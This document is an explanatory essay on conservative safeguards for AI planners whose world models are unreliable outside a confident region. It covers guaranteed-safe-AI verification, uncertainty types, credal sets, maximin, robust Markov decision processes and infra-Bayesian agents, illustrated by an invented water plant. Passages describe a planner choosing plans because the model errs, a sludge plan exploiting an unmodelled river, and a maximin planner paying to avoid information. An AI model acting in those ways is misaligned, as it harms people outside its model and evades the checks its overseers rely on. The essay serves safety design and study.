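# Conservatism toward actions whose consequences fall outside a world model's confident region

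## What the rule asks and what it is meant to catch

An AI system that plans ahead needs a world model, which is a mathematical description that predicts what happens when the system acts. No world model is reliable everywhere. Engineers fit it to limited data or build it from theories that hold only under certain conditions, and outside those limits its predictions can be badly wrong without looking any different from the good ones. The model's confident region is the set of states and actions for which people take its predictions to be reliable. One proposed safeguard restricts plans that would take the world outside this region, by lowering their scores, forbidding the system to carry them out, or requiring a human to decide.

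### Plans, models and proofs

The safeguard matters most where safety is supposed to rest on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which an AI system's output takes effect only after a formal check. The check uses the world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification formally defines which predicted outcomes are acceptable. Using the world model, the verifier proves that a plan meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. The AI system that produced the plan can remain a black box.

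In the formal version, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A set with only one distribution gives an ordinary probabilistic model, and a closed convex set is called a credal set. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick actions based on what it has observed so far. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy passes if the result is in a permissible range. The resulting guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or, more weakly, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer.

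Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these methods. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper" has become less likely, and that the programme has moved £18 million from machine-learning work into tools for formal modeling and verification. The guarantees it aims for are still relative to a formal model.

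A requirement such as "no human comes to harm" enters the proof as a statement about the model's variables, so the proof can't cover anything the model has no variable for. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail through bugs of its own, but they had no such guarantee for the descent or for what a short circuit might do to the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even flawless verification of the code would not reduce the other 80%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the problem around, because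 someone now has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough.

In defining guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and that it overapproximate them conservatively where feasible. An overapproximating model allows for everything the world might really do, along with some things it never would. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true without being exact. Formal methods separate soundness (everything the model states is true) from completeness (everything true follows from the model), and according to the reply, safety needs soundness. Similarly, the model need not predict what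 a person will do if it lists a set of things the person might do and the verifier checks the plan against each of them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that models are imprecise, but a weaker one to the complaint that they leave things out, because a model can bound temperature only if it has a temperature variable. The clause about covering all relevant effects is an instruction to whoever builds the model. The verifier takes the model as given, so it cannot check whether the builder followed that instruction.

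### Staying where the model is good

Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a simple way to discount a proof when the model may be wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. But for most models no single value of ε is plausible, because the model may err very rarely in conditions like those its builders tested and almost always in conditions nobody has tried. How far to trust the proof therefore depends on which conditions the plan leads to.

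The paper proposes writing this dependence into the specification when the world model has been formally verified as a faithful abstraction of the laws of physics. Physics is unfinished, but its best theories appear to be completely accurate in certain domains; the effects of quantum gravity, for instance, seem irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification should therefore also require that the system never leave the domains where the theories are known to be accurate. A proof that the system meets the specification then also shows that the system stays within the domains where the proof can be trusted.

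The idea works well in physics because a theory's limits can often be stated in its own terms. Newtonian mechanics fails near the speed of light, and speed is a Newtonian quantity, so a Newtonian model can be used to check whether a plan stays slow enough. Even in physics, the requirement guards only against wrong laws. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

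A model learned from data doesn't come with a statement of its limits. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that a physics simulator may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator carries assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. A learned model's confident region therefore has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that in current systems, the operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds on which a safety argument depends are often outside the world model.

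Recent proposals for learned models are much like the physics proposal, but they use estimated uncertainty instead of a theory's known domain. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls for strict uncertainty thresholds in the component that simulates a machine's next moves, so that execution stops whenever predictions extrapolate into unsafe states.

Such a threshold is needed more in planning than in forecasting. A forecaster encounters the model's errors as they arise, whereas a planner compares many candidate actions and keeps the one with the best predicted result. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is that the winning plan was chosen because of a prediction error. The rule is meant to catch plans that look good because the model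 is wrong about them. Powerful systems may also cause the unfamiliar conditions themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise designers to assume from the start that conditions will drift away from the training data.

### Four kinds of ignorance

A model can fail to determine an outcome for quite different reasons, and a safeguard that responds to one of them may miss another.

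The most familiar source of uncertainty is randomness. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) points out that two patients with identical values on every predictor in the best possible medical model may still have different outcomes. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains even when the mechanism is known. The model can still give the odds correctly, so this uncertainty is no reason to distrust it. If the odds are too bad, the safety specification can reject the plan.

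Too little data is a different matter. Engineers who design a building estimate the long-term statistics of the wind from historical records. The wind is random, but the engineers' picture of its randomness also depends on how much they have recorded, and *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* uses the case to show how the two conditions coexist. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an introduction to the attempts to formalize the distinction. In the standard Bayesian treatment the prediction of an outcome *y* for an input *x*, given data *D*, averages over the model's unknown parameters θ:

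p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The first factor under the integral represents randomness that would remain even if θ were known exactly, and the second represents the uncertainty about θ that remains given the data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) qualifies the usual claim that this second part vanishes as data accumulate, saying that it does so if the model is well specified, meaning roughly that some value of θ describes the real process.

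That condition fails when the mechanism is wrong, because then no hypothesis under consideration is true. This is called misspecification. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, for example, trained in a simulated arena where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The builders approximated it with three extra springs. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, this was good enough to beat most human players, though nobody has certified how large its error can get. More data would shrink the uncertainty about θ, here the best values for the springs, towards zero, but the model would still be wrong because rubber doesn't behave exactly like three springs. Misspecification also distorts the uncertainty estimates that a cautious system would rely on. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that methods that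 ignore this bias overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty, so a system that trusted their estimates would attribute part of its own error to chance.

Last, the model may lack a variable. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) attributes the failure to an analysis that gave too little weight to how the seals' resilience depended on launch-day temperature, which was outside the calibrated range. Analysts compute a confidence interval within a model, so a quantity that the model omits cannot make the interval wider. This general point is a logical one, so it doesn't depend much on the authority of the review, whose prose Fauriat discloses was written by a language model. An omitted cause that varied during data collection may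 at least show up as unexplained scatter, but a consequence that nobody recorded produces no scatter in the data. An unmodeled effect is a real consequence of an action that no variable or mechanism of the world model represents.

Missing variables are an ordinary defect in learned models. Wang and colleagues observe that some models keep only the information that helps with their task. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves and never reconstructs the observations. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action, and training for the task does not require the model to distinguish them.

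*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* counts the choice of predictors as part of epistemic uncertainty, while Fauriat uses a separate category, "ontological" uncertainty, for doubt about whether the model has the right variables. For a safeguard, the labels matter less than what reduces the uncertainty, and more data of the same kind reduces only the part that comes from having too little data.

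### The rule, and three plans to try it on

In general form the rule has two steps. The system, or a monitor attached to it, first estimates for each plan π how little the model's predictions for that plan deserve confidence; call the estimate *u*(π). It then acts on the estimate in one of three ways:

- It can penalize, ranking plans by score minus λ*u*(π), where the constant λ sets how much score a unit of doubt costs.
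- It can forbid, discarding every plan for which *u*(π) exceeds a threshold.
- It can refer, handing plans above the threshold to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose an action in the system's place.

A design can combine these responses and repeat the check while the plan is running. The quality of *u* limits how well any of them can work. Ideally, *u* would rise with the model's ignorance but not with ordinary randomness, since a model can be confident about the odds of a fair coin toss without being able to predict the result.

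An imaginary water-treatment plant, with invented numbers, can illustrate the rule. Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications. The plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle. An AI system proposes operating plans, and a world model predicts from the coagulant dose how cloudy the treated water will be. Cloudiness, or turbidity, is measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU), and the safety specification sets a limit of 1.0 NTU. The plant's engineers have fitted five versions of the model to the same operating records, which cover doses from 10 to 40 milligrams per liter. Each plan is also scored on how well it serves the plant's other aims, such as low cost.

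| Plan | Dose (mg/L) | Score | Turbidity predicted by the five models (NTU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| C | 30 | 13 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

Plan A is routine. Its dose lies in the middle of the records, and the five models nearly agree.

Plan B has the highest score and a dose of 70, far beyond anything in the records. The data kept the five models' predictions close together at a dose of 30, but at 70 the predictions differ widely. At least one model predicts very clear water, and at least one predicts nearly twice the permitted turbidity. A verifier using only one model could pass or reject the plan, depending on which model the engineers installed.

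Plan C treats the water exactly as plan A does. It earns its three extra points by discharging the plant's sludge into a nearby river, which saves money on waste. The world model has no variable for the river, so all five versions receive a dose of 30, as they do for A, and return the same predictions.

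## Sets of probabilities and choice by the worst case

The five versions of the water plant's model make different predictions about plan B, the untried dose of 70 milligrams per liter. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Suppose this gives a 50% chance of breaching the turbidity limit, and that the operators have run another plan 1,000 times and breached the limit 500 times. Both plans then have a probability of 50%, so a planner that works only with probabilities can't tell that one figure was measured and the other was a guess.

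### Two kinds of fifty percent

The economist Daniel Ellsberg turned this into a famous puzzle in 1961. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) presents it with two urns. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II holds 100 balls, red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. Each bet names an urn and a color, and pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that color. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but they value bets on urn II less than bets on urn I.

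No single probability explains this. Someone who thinks red has probability *q* in urn II and cares only about expected money should value the red bet at 100*q* dollars and the black bet at 100(1 − *q*). These values add up to $100 whatever *q* is, as do the values of the two bets on urn I, so the bets on urn II can't both be worth less than those on urn I.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a second version with one urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colors, the first preference requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y and therefore b > r.

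The pattern is common in experiments, though some studies have found it less often than its fame suggests. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) explain it as a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it. So the choices alone don't show that a rational agent needs more than one probability.

The better argument is that a single probability doesn't record how much evidence is behind it. John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of the evidence, and wrote in 1921 that new evidence adds to it whether the probability rises or falls. Bayesians can answer that the weight appears in how much new evidence would change the probability. If someone starts with a uniform prior and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.505. With no tosses seen, the first head moves it from 0.5 to 0.67. That answer is correct, but expected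 value uses only the current probability, so it gives no reason to prefer the tested coin today. A planner could subtract something from an action's value when its probabilities would change easily, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that would depart from standard theory as much as using several probabilities does.

### Lower expectations and the maximin rule

The alternative is to represent a state of belief by a credal set *K* of probability distributions. Each distribution *p* in the set gives an expected value for a quantity *f*, such as a plan's score. The lower expectation is the smallest of these values, and the upper expectation is the largest:

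E̲[f] = min over p in K of E_p[f]

E̅[f] = max over p in K of E_p[f]

If the probability of red in urn II can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either color has a lower expectation of $40 and an upper expectation of $60. Requiring *K* to be convex does not change the minimum expected value, because a mixture of two distributions gives an expected value between theirs.

The maximin rule picks the option with the highest lower expectation. In the urn with 90 marbles, the lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, since there may be no blue marbles. It is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The rule therefore picks red over blue and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", a pair of choices that no single probability distribution could explain.

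Kosoy points out that the mathematics is the same as for a game between two players with opposed interests, except that the opponent is imaginary and represents aversion to the uncertainty that has no probability. Randomizing can therefore help. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on in urn II has an expected payoff of 100(½*q* + ½(1 − *q*)), or $50 for every value of *q*, while each fixed bet guarantees an expected payoff of only $40.

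Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler included this kind of hedging in their 1989 axioms for the rule. Under their uncertainty aversion axiom, if an agent is indifferent between two options, it considers a random mixture of them at least as good as either. Under certainty independence, mixing both options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, and people's typical choices in Ellsberg's bets violate that stronger requirement. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that, under some standard background conditions, an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if by maximin over some closed convex set of probabilities. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call the axioms natural. The theorem doesn't specify which set to use, and a lower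 expectation is a guarantee only if the set contains a distribution that describes the real situation.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* builds a general theory on a different foundation. The lower expectation of a bet is the highest price the agent will pay for it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price the agent will sell it for. For urn II, the agent buys at $40 or less, sells at $60 or more, and may decline to trade in between. An agent with a single probability has no such gap, so it must find at least one side of every bet acceptable. Walley's main requirement is that an agent's prices never combine into a certain loss. Prices computed as the minimum expectation over a set of ordinary probability distributions always satisfy it.

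### How missing data widen the set

A safeguard needs a set of probabilities that is narrow where there are data and wide where there are none. Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) gives a simple way to construct one. His standard example is a bag of colored marbles whose contents are completely unknown, but the same calculation works for an action that may or may not cause harm.

An ordinary Bayesian starts with a prior guess *t* for the probability of harm and gives it a weight of *s* observations. After *k* harms in *n* trials, the probability of harm in the next trial is

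(k + st) / (n + s)

Someone with no prior information has no good reason to choose one value of *t* over another. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model keeps all of them, from just above 0 to just below 1, and updates each by Bayes' rule. The probability of harm in the next trial then lies in the interval

[ k/(n + s), (k + s)/(n + s) ]

With *s* = 2 and no harms, the upper bound is 1 before any trials, 0.2 after 8 and 0.01 after 198. An untested action gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. The plan with 500 breaches in 1,000 runs gets an interval from 0.499 to 0.501, so the model separates a measured fifty percent from one that only reflects a lack of data. The interval's width is *s*/(*n* + *s*), which doesn't depend on *k*. The width would be a reasonable *u*(π), the estimate of how little confidence a prediction deserves, because it is larger when data are scarce and isn't affected by ordinary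 randomness.

Another advantage of Walley's interval is that it doesn't depend on how finely the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose six draws from the bag include one red marble. With a uniform Bayesian prior, the probability that the next marble is red is 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 2/9 if they are red, blue and green. Walley's interval with *s* = 2 is 1/8 to 3/8 in both cases. This helps an analyst who can't list all the possible outcomes in advance.

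The upper bound limits a prediction about the next trial and is not a statistical confidence limit on the true rate of harm. An action that causes harm 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of causing no harm in 198 trials.

The calculation also assumes that all the trials are alike. If the plant's operators treat each dose as a separate action, the model ignores the distance between doses, so a dose of 41 milligrams per liter is as untested as a dose of 70, even though the records go up to 40. The model also leaves out harms that nobody records. Thousands of uneventful days at a dose of 30 would give plan C a tiny upper bound on the probability of a turbidity breach but no information about the river.

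### How large should the set be?

One objection is that the result depends heavily on *s*, which someone has to choose. The table gives the upper bound on the probability of harm after *n* harmless trials.

| Trials without harm | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 198 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.048 |

If the safety specification allows at most a 1% probability of harm, an action needs 99 × *s* harmless trials to qualify, which is 99 trials when *s* = 1 and 990 when *s* = 10.

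Some choice of *s* is unavoidable. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes the two extremes. As *s* approaches zero, a single harmless trial is enough to bring the probability of harm on the next trial close to zero. As *s* grows without limit, the set grows to include every distribution, and no amount of data narrows it. Philosophers call the general form of this second problem belief inertia. An agent who starts with every possible probability for a hypothesis, from 0 to 1, still has every possible probability after updating on ordinary evidence. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance. His model avoids it because each prior in the set has limited weight.

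However, this escape depends on a sensor that never misses harm. The set includes priors that put the probability of harm arbitrarily close to 1, and a harmless trial lowers the upper bound only because that trial would be impossible if harm were certain. If the sensor might have missed the harm, the upper bound stays at 1 however many harmless trials it reports.

The first of two sensible replies to the charge of arbitrariness is to tie *s* to existing practice. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) gives Walley's recommended range as 1 to 2, and Bernard gives a reason for at least 1. He asks how strongly eight successes in ten trials count against the hypothesis that the true success rate is at most one half. Standard frequentist tests and "objective" Bayesian priors give answers from 11/1024 to 56/1024, or about 1% to 5.5%, and the interval for *s* = 1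 has exactly those endpoints. An analyst who adopts *s* = 1 therefore at least covers the disagreement among the usual methods.

The other reply is to choose *s* by asking engineers a question they can answer. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, study systems with backup components, where the danger is that several components fail together. In their example, 35 of the 36 failures in a four-component system involve a single component, one involves two, and none involve three or four. The engineers' prior upper estimate for the share of failures involving three components is 0.015. With *s* = 2, the 36 observations cut this to about a nineteenth of its value, which Troffaes and colleagues consider far too fast for an event that nobody expected to see often. They suggest asking the engineers how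 many single failures they would need to see before halving their upper estimate for multiple failures. If the answer is ten, the largest value of *s* should be 10, and the upper estimate after the 36 failures is about 0.003.

They also let *s* range over an interval, here 1 to 10, instead of fixing it. The resulting set widens when the observed frequencies contradict the engineers' prior bounds, which is useful in a safeguard. The size of the set is still a matter of judgment, but the judgment is now explicit and others can dispute it.

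### Plans with several steps

An AI system's plan is usually a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situation in which the next is taken. The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving to other states, which depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single distribution over the next state with a set of possible distributions, *K*(*x*, *a*), for each state *x* and action *a*. If each set is defined by an interval for each probability, the model is called an interval Markov decision process. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the robust version to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

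The planner works backwards from the last step. The value of being in state *x* at time *t* comes from the robust Bellman equation:

V_t(x) = max over a, min over p in K(x, a), of Σ p(x′) [ r(x, a, x′) + V_{t+1}(x′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states *x*′, and *r* is the reward for that step. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same equation without the minimum.

Suppose the water plant has two days left to plan, again with invented numbers. On day 1, the routine dose earns 10 and leaves the filter clear. A new dose earns 14 but may clog the filter. The operators have tried it eight times without a clog, so with *s* = 2 the probability of a clog is between 0 and 0.2. On day 2, a plant with a clear filter earns 10. If the filter is clogged, the operators can flush it, for a sure loss of 12, or keep running, which earns 10 if the filter clears and loses 40 if it doesn't. The probability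 that it clears is between 0.3 and 0.9.

The calculation starts with day 2. In the worst case, running on is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 40 = −25, so the robust planner flushes, which gives a clogged filter a value of −12. On day 1, the routine dose is worth 10 + 10 = 20. The new dose is worth 14 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−12) = 19.6 in the worst case, so the robust planner chooses the routine dose. A planner that used the midpoint of each interval would value running on at −10 and the new dose at 22, so it would choose the new dose on day 1 and run on with a clogged filter on day 2.

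The robust choice depends on *s*. With *s* = 1, the upper probability of a clog is 1/9, the new dose is worth about 21.6 in the worst case, and the robust planner picks it. With no trials, the worst case is a certain clog and the new dose is worth 2. Under maximin, an untested action is worth as much as its worst possible outcome, so a system using maximin is cautious and risks doing very little.

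The equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst distribution for one state and action can be chosen independently of the choice for any other. This assumption is often false. Suppose someone bets $100 on red from urn II, puts the ball back, and then bets $100 on black. If the share of red balls is *q*, the two bets together have an expected payoff of 100*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = $100, whatever *q* is. A rectangular model lets *q* be 0.4 for the first draw and 0.6 for the second, as though someone refilled the urn in between, and so guarantees only $80. That guarantee is still valid, because the larger set includes the true urn, but it is needlessly cautious, and the excess caution can grow with the number of steps that share an unknown quantity.

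### Regret, and options that nobody can rank

Maximin ranks plans by their worst case alone, regardless of how much better another plan would have done. Minimax regret instead picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where a plan's regret under a given distribution is the gap between its expected score and the best expected score available under that distribution. Suppose a cautious plan scores 10 under each of two models, and a bold plan scores 30 under the first and 8 under the second. Maximin picks the cautious plan, because its worst score is 10 and the bold plan's is 8. The cautious plan's largest regret is 20, compared with 2 for the bold plan, so minimax regret picks the bold plan.

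This looks sensible when the downside is small, but regret depends on which other plans are available. If we add a reckless plan that scores −100 under the first model and 50 under the second, the largest regrets become 40 for the cautious plan, 42 for the bold plan and 130 for the reckless one. The rule then switches to the cautious plan because of an option it would never choose. This is awkward when an AI system generates its own list of plans. Maximin doesn't have this problem, and it puts a lower bound on the score, which is closer to what a safety specification requires.

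A third approach is to accept that some options can't be ranked. On one rule, a plan is better than another only if it has the higher expected score under every distribution in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed instead that a plan is admissible if it is the best available under at least one distribution in the set. Both rules can leave several plans to choose from. These plans aren't necessarily tied, because a small improvement to one plan would break a tie but may still leave the two unrankable. Having several plans left is a natural reason for a safeguard to refer the decision to a mentor, and designs that build the set from a Bayesian posterior do something close to this.

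Adam Elga (2010) raised a well-known objection to choosing with sets of probabilities. An agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other, on the same toss. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so a permissive rule allows the agent to refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Maximin applied to each bet separately is worse, because it requires the agent to refuse both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some rules forbid refusing both, as Elga later acknowledged. A planner should therefore evaluate whole policies, since maximin over complete policies accepts both bets, which have a combined worst-case expected value of 5.

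### When learning widens the set

More data usually narrow a credal set, but a single observation can widen it, an effect called dilation. Roger White's 2010 paper made dilation a standard objection to imprecise probabilities. His example uses a painted coin, but a faulty instrument works the same way. Suppose a valve at the plant is open with a well-tested probability of 50%. A lamp indicates whether it is open, but the electrician may have wired the lamp backwards, and nobody has any idea how likely that is. If the lamp indicates "open", the valve is open exactly when the wiring is correct, so the probability that it is open widens from 50% to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same happens if the lamp indicates "closed", because the valve is then open exactly when the wiring is reversed.

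This can lead a maximin planner to avoid information. Suppose one action earns 100 if the valve is open and nothing otherwise, and a safe action earns 30. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the first action has a lower expectation of 50, so the planner prefers it. After either reading, the first action's lower expectation is 0, so the planner switches to the safe action. Knowing this in advance, the planner would give up as much as 20 to avoid looking, which is a bad incentive for a safeguard to create. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, discuss the alleged conflict with a principle named after the statistician I. J. Good, that one should always wait for relevant information if it is free.

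Defenders reply that the widening is reasonable. Engineers who disagree about the wiring could all start at 50% for the valve, update correctly on the lamp, and end up far apart. The probabilities in a credal set spread apart in the same way. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a considerably broader class of theories, so giving up imprecise probabilities wouldn't necessarily remove them.

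That may be enough to defend dilation as a description of belief, but it doesn't fix the planner. One fix is to commit in advance to a complete policy. "Take the first action whatever the lamp indicates" still has a lower expectation of 50, and it remains available after the planner looks at the lamp. The loss comes from planning again with the widened set. Another fix is to impose rectangularity. If the valve's probability can take any value after each reading, a rectangular set must allow any value beforehand too, so the planner takes the safe action from the start. This makes its choices consistent but discards the well-tested 50%. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with such sets, changes the updating rule so that later choices agree with the original plan.

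### Joining models together

Large world models consist of parts that different people build and test, and sets of probabilities are harder to combine than single distributions. Combining even two precise probabilities can produce an interval. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail with probability 0.1, and nobody knows how the failures are related. The probability that both fail can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, whereas an engineer who assumed independence would put it at 0.01. The difference matters in practice because, as Troffaes and colleagues note, common-cause failures contribute heavily to the unreliability of systems with backups.

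The order in which a program runs two components can also affect the result, even when they are unconnected and the order shouldn't matter. For example, one component might toss a fair coin and the other make an unknown choice between heads and tails. If the program runs the choice first, the probability that the two agree is exactly 50%. If it runs the coin first, the usual mathematics of convex sets allows the choice to depend on the toss, so the probability of agreement can be anything from 0% to 100%.

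Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton solve this problem in *Compositional Imprecise Probability* (2025) by naming each unknown choice and tracking the names as components are joined. Components share an unknown only if they refer to the same name, and the order of the program alone can't make a choice depend on a coin toss. The bounds are tighter than those from the usual convex sets. According to Aryal and colleagues, Edalat and colleagues (2026) treat credal sets as mathematical objects that an analyst can refine step by step. These results provide rules for assembling a large model from imprecise parts, but someone still has to decide how wide to make the set for each part.

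## Infra-Bayesian agents and models that describe only part of the world

Taking the worst case over the water plant's five models protects the plant only if one of the five, or a mixture of them, describes what happens there. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses a learner considers. The standard guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on this assumption, which is almost certainly false for a system that acts in the open world.

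### Why the truth is missing from the list

Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it. Approximate models are of limited help because their guarantees typically require the approximation to be good everywhere, and realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions.

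Other learners in the environment add a further difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy is on some list. Kosoy and Pathak note that the list may not include a strategy that does well against everything on it. At least one player may then face a strategy they never considered.

A learner whose list of hypotheses omits the truth can fail in very simple situations. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner that repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one, and sees a 0 or a 1 after each choice. Under every hypothesis on its list, the observations are independent random draws. One possible policy plays the bad action until the observations stop alternating perfectly, then switches permanently to the good action. If the observations are fair coin tosses, this policy plays the bad action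 for three rounds on average, so by the usual standard it has learned very well. But if the observations keep alternating, it plays the bad action forever.

A longer list would include the alternating pattern, but the same trick works with a more complicated pattern, such as one with a 1 at every square-free position. The essay concedes that the policy looks contrived and that training might never produce it. Still, the example shows that good performance on the list does not guarantee good performance off it.

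### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism as an answer in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that a learner that can't find the true environment may still learn some of its properties. In its example, every other bit in a sequence is 0. The remaining bits may follow a rule too complicated for any computer, but a learner can still discover the pattern of 0s and rely on it.

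A hypothesis in this theory is therefore a set of environments. It constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. It is true if the real environment is in the set. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a set with one member. The learner can hold many hypotheses and put a prior over them, as a Bayesian does. It takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, so it doesn't have to plan for every conceivable disaster. If one hypothesis says that a pump fails on at most 1% of days, and the pump's behavior fits that hypothesis, the learner can come to rely on that limit.

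Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probability distributions describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but describing people's behavior takes a set of distributions, because their reactions to the robot may be hard to predict. A model's confident region can be expressed in the same way. The hypothesis assigns each action a single distribution inside the region and allows every outcome outside the region. A maximin planner then has no reason to leave the region as long as some plan inside it guarantees more than the worst possible outcome. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers a related construction that merges detailed states into coarser ones, so the agent can ignore the detailed dynamics and still have a performance guarantee for the full model.

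In the water plant example, plans A and C treat the water identically, but C discharges the sludge into the river, and the original model had no variable for the river. Suppose the engineers add a variable for whether fish die downstream each day, and subtract 50 points from the score on any day when they do. Their hypothesis fixes the turbidity at about 0.3 NTU for both plans. It rules out fish deaths under plan A, which puts nothing in the river, but allows the probability *q* of fish deaths under plan C to be anything from 0 to 1.

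Plan A scores 10 for certain. Plan C has an expected score of 13 − 50*q*, which ranges from 13 down to −37. Maximin picks plan A without requiring an estimate of *q*.

### Updating without changing the plan

An agent that learns as it goes needs a weight for each probability distribution in its set. Suppose one distribution gives an observation a probability of 0.5, another gives it 0.01, and the agent then makes that observation. If the agent updates each distribution separately and treats the results equally, it ignores that the first gave the observation 50 times the probability the second did.

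It also needs an offset. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with two possible environments. In both, a fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. It should clearly say "tails" when the coin lands tails, which leaves two policies to compare if it doesn't randomize:

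| Policy | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

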